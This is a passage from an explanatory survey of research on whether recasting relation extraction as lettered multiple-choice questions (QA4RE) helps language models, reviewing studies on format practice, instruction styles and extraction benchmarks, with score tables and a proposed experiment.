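Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute, *r* is the accuracy from guessing, and *c<sub>e</sub>* is the level of (log) compute below which models only guess. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

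They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. More than 90% of the lead disappeared on both tests. As a check, they took only older models, gave one copy of each the extra training and left the other copy alone. This produced a gap much like the original one, and training both copies on the task data removed it again:

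| Gap in points | MMLU, before | MMLU, after the same training | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training against the same models without it | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

These results could mean that the extra data taught the older models facts and methods, and not just a format. To find out, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote two other benchmarks. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the answer-text format. In the new version, the prompt listed the options and the model chose one, as in MMLU:

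| Gap between newer and older models | Answer-text format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder set | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

On the same questions, the newer models had a large lead only when they had to choose from a list. Switching MMLU to the answer-text format shrank the gap to 0.8 points. So the newer models were better at multiple choice, but they didn't seem to know more than older models of equal compute. Practice on other multiple-choice questions gave the older models the same ability. The 5 to 25 solved examples in the test prompts evidently weren't enough to make up for the missing practice.

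This is strong evidence that the advantage of a multiple-choice prompt depends on training. It also makes it more likely that practice in pretraining partly explains why base models gained from lettered options in Lee and colleagues' comparison, and why code-davinci-002 gained from QA4RE. Neither result shows that lettered prompts help a model that has had no practice with them.

Pythia, one family in the study, comes close to that condition. Its base models were pretrained on a public collection of texts that probably contains little benchmark-like data. Every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining included instruction data, did far better. After the same fine-tuning, models from the two families with similar compute scored about equally. A model without practice on the format may therefore gain nothing from a lettered prompt, even when it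 has the knowledge to answer. That could be why text-davinci-001 did worse with QA4RE, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many lettered questions it trained on.

### Training on one format or on four

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the training directly to test how far practice on one format carries over to others. They took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and used language models to rewrite each one in four formats. To give an invented example, a question about which planet is nearest the Sun could list four planets, ask whether "Mercury is the nearest planet to the Sun" is true, leave a blank for the name, or simply ask for the answer.

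Each format had three wordings, and a model had to get at least two of them right for the question to count as solved in that format. No question appeared in both training and test data. These are the results for GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Further training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open question | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
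| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice, with a random 30% of questions in all formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points, left accuracy on open questions unchanged, and slightly lowered accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions. If the model had learned more about the subjects, its other scores should have risen too. The training runs in the middle two rows used the same number of examples, so the wider gains in the third row come from the variety of formats, not from extra training. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The share of questions it solved in all four formats went from 6.7% to 6.8% with multiple-choice training and to 13.4% with training on every format.

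This is the cleanest evidence for the first half of the alignment hypothesis, that practice on a format improves performance in that format specifically. It is weaker evidence for the second half, that a rare task benefits from being recast in a practiced format. The test questions came from the same six benchmarks as the training questions, so the model was not applying a familiar format to an unfamiliar kind of task.

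The results also suggest that developers could train on common tasks in many formats, so that users would have less need to find the right one. Liu and colleagues got much of the benefit by expanding only 30% of the questions. Larger models may need this training less. Before it, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, more than the 9-billion-parameter model did after it. Some of the remaining failures probably come from faulty rewriting of the questions, since human checkers judged that only about 92% of a sample of rewritten questions kept the original answer.

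### T0 on an unfamiliar style of prompt

Even a model trained on instructions can also fail because new ones are written in an unfamiliar style. Wang and colleagues compared finished models on the unseen English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. T0 scored 32.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. The base model of the same size scored 30.2, and copying the answer from one of the examples in the prompt scored 28.5. T0's instruction tuning thus seemed to add about two points. A model of the same size, also from the T5 family, scored 62.0 after training on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

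They suspect the style of the prompts was the cause. T0 had trained on short templates, but these prompts had a long definition of the task followed by two solved examples. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the comparison, because the model that scored 62.0 had also trained on many more tasks. T0 may also have struggled because it had to write out its answers, whereas in its original tests it mostly had to rank a few permitted ones.

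Another experiment in the same study is more informative because it changed the training format and kept the tasks fixed. Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on different parts of the instructions, then tested every model on every version:

| Trained on | Tested on the definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
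| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained on definitions scored 22.6 points higher than the model trained on examples when the prompt contained only a definition, and 12.9 points lower when it contained only examples. Neither kind of prompt was better for every model, so the format a model was trained on determined which kind worked better for it. The model trained on both formats did nearly as well as each model trained on only one, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that mixed formats make a model more flexible.

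However, a definition and a set of examples contain different information, and learning to use a definition is a more substantial skill than getting used to a layout. QA4RE and the direct prompt are more alike, since both describe the same relations and include the same sentence, so the performance gap between them may depend much less on training.

### Converting instructions to one format

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, tried to remove differences in style by converting instructions automatically. They gave GPT-3.5 three pairs of instructions, each showing one task in the old and new styles, and had it convert another instruction to the new style. For example, "Translate to Spanish" becomes a full definition that specifies an English sentence as the input and a Spanish one as the output.

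One experiment tested a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, on unseen tasks from four other collections and changed only the prompts. With the original prompts, the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones in 4.6% of cases. Using simple rules to put each item into the training format raised this to 34.3%, and using GPT-3.5 for the conversion raised it to 36.3%. T0 had difficulty with Super-NaturalInstructions, and this model likewise did badly on prompts from T0's pool, at 6.6%.

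Much of the jump of about 30 points may have come from solved examples rather than from matching formats. The new layout had a place for such examples, and the rules filled it with items from the other collection's training data. GPT-3.5 added a further 2.0 to 3.6 points across four versions of the layout. That gain isn't purely an effect of format, because GPT-3.5 also wrote a definition of the task where the rules left a blank.

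In the other experiment, Liang and colleagues changed the training data by adding tasks from three other collections to Super-NaturalInstructions, one collection at a time, either in their original style or converted. On unseen tasks in the Super-NaturalInstructions style, the average exact-match score was 38.2% with the original style, 38.8% with tasks converted by the rules and 38.7% with tasks converted by GPT-3.5. A gain of about half a point is very small for the work of rewriting whole collections. The training data already included hundreds of tasks in the right style, so adding more may have taught the model little.

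Results from a smaller mixture fit this explanation. With 20 tasks in the test style and 20 different tasks from T0's pool, converting the added tasks to the test style raised the score from 28.3% to 30.7%. The effect of practice on a format may therefore level off early. If it does, raising question answering from 20% to 50% of a large mixture would do little for QA4RE, and going from almost no such questions to a moderate number would matter more.

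The conversions also contained mistakes. For one inference task, GPT-3.5 was supposed to supply an example of a wrong answer but gave a correct one, along with an explanation that showed it was correct. Recasting a rare task automatically is likely to introduce some errors of this kind.

### When facts become available in each format

Format also matters during pretraining. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, measured a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at 105 points in its training. They tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats. They counted a format as available once the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts with it:

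| Format | Training step |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Choosing the incorrect option | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | Final stage of pretraining |

The model could complete "The capital city of France is" before it could reliably choose Paris from a list, even though the multiple-choice prompt contained the correct answer. Following instructions can't be the only difficulty, because the fill-in-the-blank prompts had instructions too.

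The delay for multiple choice, from step 70,000 to step 99,000, is only two checkpoints, since checkpoints were saved about 14,000 steps apart in a main training stage of about 1.4 million steps. Multiple choice also had to meet a higher threshold. Elhelo and colleagues rescaled each probability to allow for guessing and required 0.6 on the new scale. With four options, that means a raw probability of 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 for an open question. The last two formats arrived much later, which is harder to explain in this way.

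Results for single facts are more persuasive. Once a model could retrieve a fact in one format and was competent in a second, it should have been able to retrieve the fact in the second. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, it still couldn't by the expected step. Facts that the model first retrieved by completing a sentence usually became available in other formats, but facts it first retrieved by multiple choice often didn't. Choosing the correct answer from a list is therefore weak evidence that a model could give the same answer unaided.

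Elhelo and colleagues didn't count how often each format occurred in the training data, and they leave open whether that frequency explains the differences. Their tests also concern remembered facts, whereas relation extraction depends on the sentence in the prompt. Still, the results make it more plausible that a model has a skill it can use with QA4RE but not with the direct prompt, or the reverse.

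### Learning a format and learning a task

A relation extraction model has to decide whether "Ana Silva of Porto" implies residence, which is part of the task, and write the label `per:cities_of_residence` exactly, which is part of the format. Training that improved only the label writing would raise F1 without improving the model's judgement, so researchers need more than an F1 score to tell which of the two a model has learned.

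In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write practical instructions, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker. Each answer had to have a fixed number of steps, and a judge model checked whether any mistake would prevent the user from reaching the goal. Rewarding answers that the judge accepted raised scores by more than 10 points on three models. But the training also rewarded correctly numbered steps, so part of the gain could have come from learning the format.

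Researchers tested this by applying the same later training to different pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They reasoned that if the model were only learning a format, an early checkpoint should gain about as much as a late one. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points at 10% of pretraining and 20.3 points at the end. Supervised training on example answers added only 3.4 to 5.4 points at any stage. The large gains therefore depended on abilities from pretraining, which the model would hardly need just to learn a format such as numbered steps.

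Formatting errors support the same conclusion, because OLMo 3 32B had mostly learned the format long before it stopped improving at the task. By training step 66,000, it wrote the wrong number of steps in 1.2% of cases and scored 17.1. By step 656,000, the error rate had fallen by less than a percentage point, but the score had risen to 32.3.

Another test by Chang and colleagues is less favourable to this conclusion. They expected gains from format to carry over to every topic and gains in substance to depend on the topics in the training data. Reinforcement learning on science topics alone raised the overall score of Qwen3 8B by 9.4 points, almost as much as the 10.1 points from training on all 14 topics. Training on food alone raised it by 5.6 points. By this test, much of the gain seems to come from format. It could also come from a general skill, such as remembering to state times and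 quantities, which is useful for both recipes and repairs.

A model can learn a habit that is broader than a layout and narrower than a whole task, so it seems best to consider such habits as well as format and task. For QA4RE, one such habit would be comparing every option with the sentence before choosing. Multiple-choice practice might teach this habit, which would help with relation extraction even if the options had no letters.

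### An experiment that could decide the matter

Researchers could test the alignment hypothesis directly by training the same base model on mixtures with different shares of question answering and relation extraction, then testing each version with both prompts. A recent base model has probably had so much multiple-choice practice in pretraining that adding more would change little, and the hypothesis would seem to fail. Pythia would be a better choice because its pretraining data is public and its models score at chance on MMLU. Its 6.9-billion-parameter version might be large enough to compare 19 relations in one prompt, which the smaller FLAN-T5 models seemed unable to do.

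One workable design has four levels of question answering, counted by training examples:

- no question answering;
- 10% lettered multiple-choice questions;
- 40% lettered multiple-choice questions;
- 40% the same questions with no options and the answers written out.

Comparing the two 40% mixtures would separate practice with lettered options from practice at answering questions. Each level would be combined with relation extraction at 0%, 0.5% and 5% of examples, always using the direct prompt. With three random seeds for each of the 12 mixtures, there would be 36 training runs. A project of this size is realistic, since Jang and colleagues trained 296 experts, though they updated only small added layers.

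The rest of each mixture should come from the same set of other tasks, with the total number of examples fixed. Otherwise a mixture with more questions might also have less variety. QA4RE requires the model to find what follows from a sentence, which is also what natural language inference trains. The simplest solution is to leave inference out of every mixture, then add it in a separate run.

For a mixture with a share *q* of lettered questions and a share *r* of relation extraction, the gain from recasting is

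$$G(q, r) = F^{\text{QA}}(q, r) - F^{\text{direct}}(q, r)$$

where *F* is again the F1 score. Suppose that with no questions in training, the model scores 35 with the direct prompt and 37 with QA4RE, and that with 40% lettered questions it scores 36 and 45. The gain grows from 2 points to 9, so practice accounts for 7 of them. If the scores were instead 35 and 42 without the questions and 36 and 43 with them, the gain would be 7 points in both cases, and practice would account for none of it.

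The views make different predictions:

| View | Effect of adding lettered questions, with no relation extraction | Effect of adding relation extraction in direct form |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied tasks are enough | Little change with either prompt | Little change with either prompt |
| Question answering transfers to most tasks | Both scores rise, even if the training answers are written out | Small further rise |
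| Only similar tasks help | Little change, unless the questions require inference | Both scores rise |
| Rare tasks should be recast as common ones | QA4RE's score rises and the direct score hardly moves | The direct score catches up |
| Models should train on the rare task | Little change with either prompt | The direct score rises sharply and may pass QA4RE's |
| The lettered prompt is simply clearer | QA4RE leads by the same amount at every share, including zero | No firm prediction |

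To test the first view properly, researchers would also have to vary the number of other tasks, because its supporters could accept that a mixture of only ten tasks gains nothing from more questions and still hold that view.

Before comparing prompts, the researchers should adjust each model's tendency to choose "no relation" on a development set, so that F1 can't rise just because a model names relations more readily. They should also score each prompt twice, once with free answers and once with answers restricted to the permitted ones. If adding relation extraction raises the direct score only when answers are free, the model has mainly learned to write the labels. If the score also rises when answers are restricted, the model has become better at choosing between relations.

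Super-NaturalInstructions used the kind of grid of training and test formats this experiment needs, but it varied the parts of the instructions rather than the shares of task types. Liu and colleagues' rewritten questions could supply both 40% mixtures, since they include the same questions with and without options. The relation extraction data and both prompts have been public since 2023.

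## Whether the gain extends to other tasks and newer models

The QA4RE study tested only relation extraction, on models that are now long out of date. Later studies also find that questions can help a model extract information, but the gain seems to depend less on the question form than on the information in the question and how good the direct prompt already was. No one seems to have tested QA4RE against the direct prompt on current models yet.

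Multiple choice suits only extraction tasks with a closed label list, such as TACRED, where the correct answer is always among the options. In open extraction, such as finding every side effect in a medical report, the model has to find the answer in the text, and nobody can write the options in advance. Both kinds of task can be phrased as questions.

### One yes/no question per relation

In *Revisiting Large Language Models as Zero-shot Relation Extractors*, Li, Wang and Ke (2023) turned relation extraction into a series of yes/no questions, a method they call SumAsk. For each relation that fits the entities' types, ChatGPT summarises how the two entities are related, turns the relation into a question such as "Does Ana Silva live in Porto?", and answers it from the summary. If every answer is no, the method returns "no relation". If several are yes, it picks the relation whose outputs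 vary least across repeated runs of each step, on the assumption that consistent outputs indicate higher confidence.

These scores all come from the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on TACRED. Both studies filtered relations by entity type, but each drew its own 1,000 test items:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, QA4RE study | 32.1 | 74.8 | 44.9 |
| QA4RE | 32.8 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
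| Direct, SumAsk study | 33.8 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| SumAsk | 62.2 | 53.8 | 57.7 |

Li and colleagues list QA4RE at 59.4, slightly ahead of SumAsk, but QA4RE's score was obtained with text-davinci-003. When both methods use the same model, SumAsk leads by 13.5 points because its precision is nearly twice as high, although its recall is lower. QA4RE predicted about two relations for every real one, while SumAsk predicted about 0.9.

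The two direct prompts differ by 8.6 points, which is more than any GPT-3.5 model gained on average from QA4RE. Differences between the samples may explain some of this gap, but recall was 75% in one study and 39% in the other, which suggests that the prompts' wording mattered too.

SumAsk's gain also depends heavily on the step that chooses between several yes answers. When Li and colleagues chose at random instead, F1 on TACRED fell from 51.6 to 25.2. (The full method scores 57.7 in their main comparison, so the two experiments may use slightly different measures.) ChatGPT's answers were also more reliable for some relations than others. On FewRel, a dataset with 80 relations, it correctly answered yes in 97.1% of cases when the true relation was occupation, but in only 31.6% when it was residence, the relation in the Ana Silva example.

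Yes/no questions do have one clear advantage in that they allow several relations to be true at once. On NYT, a dataset of newspaper sentences where this often happens, SumAsk scored 65.1 and the direct prompt 18.2. On sentences with four relations, SumAsk scored 70.8 and the direct prompt 12.8, because ChatGPT tended to give only one relation when prompted directly. QA4RE also allows only one relation, since it requires a single letter as the answer.

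### A stronger direct prompt

A year later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models in Zero-shot Relation Extraction*, ran their own direct prompt on FewRel with the same version of ChatGPT. FewRel has a closed list, and every item states one of the listed relations, so the no-relation option plays no part. The table gives F1 for lists of three lengths:

| Relations in the list | SumAsk, random choice among yes answers | Direct prompt, 2023 | SumAsk | Direct prompt, 2024 |
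|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 90.3 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 74.3 |
| 15 | 23.0 | 26.7 | 42.9 | 65.5 |

SumAsk scores 5 to 19 points higher than the 2023 direct prompt but 12 to 23 points lower than the 2024 one, so whether recasting helped ChatGPT here depends on which direct prompt is the baseline.

Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because each study drew its relations at random. Liu and colleagues report two scores for their direct prompt with ten relations, 74.3 in the main results and 80.1 in a later experiment. On Wiki-ZSL, a similar dataset, the two scores are 59.4 and 71.2. But chance would have to have a very large effect to explain the 39-point gap between the two direct prompts on the longest list. On Wiki-ZSL, SumAsk beat the 2024 direct prompt by 7 points with five relations and by 2 with ten, but lost by 17 with fifteen.

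This is the strongest result against recasting relation extraction, though it concerns yes/no questions, not lettered options. The direct prompt may do better on long lists because the model can compare all the relations at once, which it can also do with QA4RE.

Liu and colleagues' method keeps the direct form. ChatGPT invents sentences for each relation, and the prompt includes the ones most similar to the test sentence. This method reached an F1 of 57.1 on TACRED and 52.7 on SemEval, compared with 44.2 and 32.3 for QA4RE with the same model. It needs no labelled data, but the prompt contains solved examples, so it isn't a zero-shot test in the sense used here. For anyone who just wants better results from an older model, invented examples look more promising than lettered options.

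### Scores that reward "no relation"

Two of the most impressive results in this literature come from counting "no relation" answers in the score. Li and colleagues report a second TACRED score for SumAsk, 79.6, and write that it beats the best fully trained model by 2.8 points. That score counts "no relation" as a label, but the trained models' scores exclude it. In the test set, 78.56% of items have no relation, so a program that always answered "no relation" would score 78.6 on the same measure, one point below SumAsk.

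Efeoglu and Paschke (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-based Relation Extraction*, add a similar sentence from the training data to a direct prompt. They report an F1 of 86.6 on TACRED with FLAN-T5 XL, and compare it with 52.2 for QA4RE. But their own error counts suggest that the 86.6 measures something else. TACRED's test set has 12,184 items with no relation. The published recall of 88.8% would mean that the model recognised 10,819 of them. Adding the 1,990 false positives gives

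$$P = \frac{10{,}819}{10{,}819 + 1{,}990} \approx 84.5\%$$

which is exactly the published precision. So the score seems to show how well the model recognises sentences *without* a relation. A program that always answered "no relation" would have 78.6% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 88.0. That is higher than the study's best score on TACRED.

On SemEval, where such items are much rarer, the extra sentence lowered FLAN-T5 XL's score from 15.4 to 14.1 but raised XXL's from 13.5 to 16.3. The retrieval study therefore gives no good reason to prefer either its prompt or QA4RE.

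### Questions in open extraction

The best recent evidence on questions comes from medicine. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, gave five models a text and a type of information to find, such as "adverse drug reaction". In one condition, the prompt had no question. In another, it had a question that experts had written or that the researchers had adapted from expert guidelines. The model wrote out its answers freely, so this is open extraction. These are averages over four datasets:

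| Model | No question | Expert question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 48.8 | 57.1 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.5 | 58.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 55.2 | 63.4 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.4 | 60.2 | +6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5 | 69.4 | +4.9 |

Every model gained, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, gained least. On PHEE, a set of short drug-safety reports, its score rose only from 83.3 to 83.4, while the smallest Qwen model gained 13.7 points. This is perhaps the closest we have to a measurement of whether the benefit shrinks as models improve. However, it is weak evidence about the effect of format, because an expert question also explains what the annotators were looking for, and a better model may need less explanation.

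Another condition in the same experiment, in which GPT-OSS wrote questions for each text without knowing the correct answers, separates form from content more clearly. It wrote about five questions per type of information, and average F1 fell from 54.5 with no question to 46.1. On posts from online health forums, recall rose from 65.7 to 76.3 but precision dropped from 37.4 to 28.8, since the extra questions led to extra answers. If the question form were enough for a model to benefit from its practice at answering questions, these prompts should have helped too.

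The study's main result is a gain of 18.6 points over expert questions. GPT-OSS wrote its questions while looking at the correct answers, used them to extract information itself, and revised them based on the results for up to five rounds. A filter removed questions that gave away an answer, but some of the remaining ones still narrow the search a lot. For a report on the effects of a drug, one question is what sleep disorder the patient developed, although the type of information was only "effect".

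Sharif and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, and the practical gain is much smaller. They trained small models to write questions without access to the answers. Questions from the best of these models averaged 62.7 on the test data, compared with 61.3 for expert questions.

Optimisation changed some of the forum-post prompts from questions into descriptions or indirect requests, according to an automatic comparison of the wording before and after. For the drug-safety reports, an earlier stage had instead changed noun phrases into questions. The comparison doesn't report how each kind of change affected scores, so it can't show that dropping the question form helped. But optimising only for correct extraction evidently doesn't strongly favour questions.

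### One prompt for everything or one for each type

Entity recognition usually uses either one prompt that lists all the entity types or a separate prompt for each type. *SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier methods of both kinds on GPT-3.5. Separate prompts scored higher than a single prompt with three entity types (77.3 against 65.2) but lower with 18 (32.4 against 56.9).

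In relation extraction, using one prompt per relation also did worse on average than a single prompt when the model had to find the entities as well. It scored 15.2 across five datasets, against 18.5 for the single prompt, though it did better on one of the five. The methods differ in more than the number of prompts, so these gaps don't measure the effect of splitting alone. They are consistent with the FewRel results, where SumAsk fell furthest behind on the longest list. A prompt about a single type doesn't lead the model to compare it with other types that might fit better.

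### Extraction written as code or JSON

A rival proposal is to write extraction tasks as code, as GoLLIE does with Python classes. Language models have already trained on a lot of code, but GoLLIE was trained further on prompts like these, so we can't tell from its scores how a code prompt would affect a model without that training.

The code itself may not be the important part. In *Do not be greedy, THINK TWICE*, Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2026) follow GoLLIE in putting the annotation guidelines in the prompt, but write them as ordinary text instead of Python. Their models answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the software blocks any output that breaks the required structure.

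*A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (Brokman, Ai and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's JSON output when it was given an explicit schema with its output when the prompt contained only a description and an example. Average F1 was 41.6 with the schema and 41.9 without it. GPT-4 followed the requested structure almost perfectly and nearly always used labels from the permitted set. One possible advantage of QA4RE was that a letter is harder to get wrong than a coded label, but a model like this probably no longer benefits from that.

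### Models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

The biomedical benchmark also shows how far a direct prompt can take newer models. Brokman and colleagues tested GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on seven datasets. The relation types come from a closed list, but the model has to find the drugs, genes and diseases itself, so the task as a whole is open. The last column gives scores for models that trained on each dataset:

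| Dataset | Relation types | GPT-4 | o1 | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (drug side effects) | 1 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 1 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 40.2 to 52.4 |
| GDA (genes and diseases) | 1 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 55.2 to 70.5 |
| DCE (beneficial drug combinations) | 3 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DDI (drug interactions) | 4 | 30.4 | 35.8 | 40.8 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 5 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 69.0 |

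The studies behind the last column calculate F1 in different ways, and for two datasets the range reflects strict and relaxed scoring. Small gaps therefore mean little, but the ChemProt gap is far too large for scoring differences to explain. The seventh dataset, BioRED, has eight relation types and dozens of relations in some texts. GPT-4 scored 9.8 on it and o1 scored 23.2.

GPT-4 and o1 seldom chose the wrong relation when they had found the right entities. They lost points by missing relations in texts that contained many, and by marking too much or too little text as an entity, such as "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" where the annotators had marked only "psychosis". Recasting the task as multiple choice wouldn't help with either problem, because a person or another model would first have to find the entities.

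GPT-5.5 has similar trouble with open extraction. Zubillaga and colleagues tested it on MUC-4, a set of news articles about attacks, kidnappings and other incidents, where the model must fill in a form for each incident. GPT-5.5 scored 29.5 without training on the task, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 42.5 after training on it and using a second trained model to choose among its answers.

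The same study found another way to raise a model's score without changing the prompt. On BETTER, a harder dataset of the same kind, untrained Qwen3 scored 16.1 with its single most likely answer. When it produced 64 answers and the software kept the one most similar to the rest, the score rose to 19.5. Using the correct answers to pick the best of the 64 would have given 36.7. Some of that is luck, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt is in the wrong format.

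*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, the June 2026 comparison that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, is the nearest recent test for a closed list. Its software picked one of ten prompt templates at random for each item. Some templates are worded as questions, such as what relationship a sentence implies between two entities, and others as commands. Because the choice was random, sorting the scores by template would show whether a question wording helps a frontier model. That analysis wouldn't test QA4RE, because every template requires the relation label as the answer and none offers lettered sentences to choose from.

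Newer models may still have room to gain from recasting. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 53.1 on TACRED when given the list of labels, while text-davinci-003, a much weaker model from 2022, scored 59.4 with QA4RE. The comparison is loose, because the older model used the type filter and was tested on only 1,000 items, and the two studies may not calculate F1 in the same way. But it is a reason not to assume that newer models no longer have the problem.

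It is unclear whether the gain from recasting shrinks as models improve. The results on medical questions suggest a smaller gain for stronger models, but they come from open extraction, and the questions included extra information. Among the GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-003 gained most from QA4RE, which suggests the opposite. Running both QA4RE prompts on a few current models, with the same items and the same type filter, would be a small experiment and would answer the question for closed lists.
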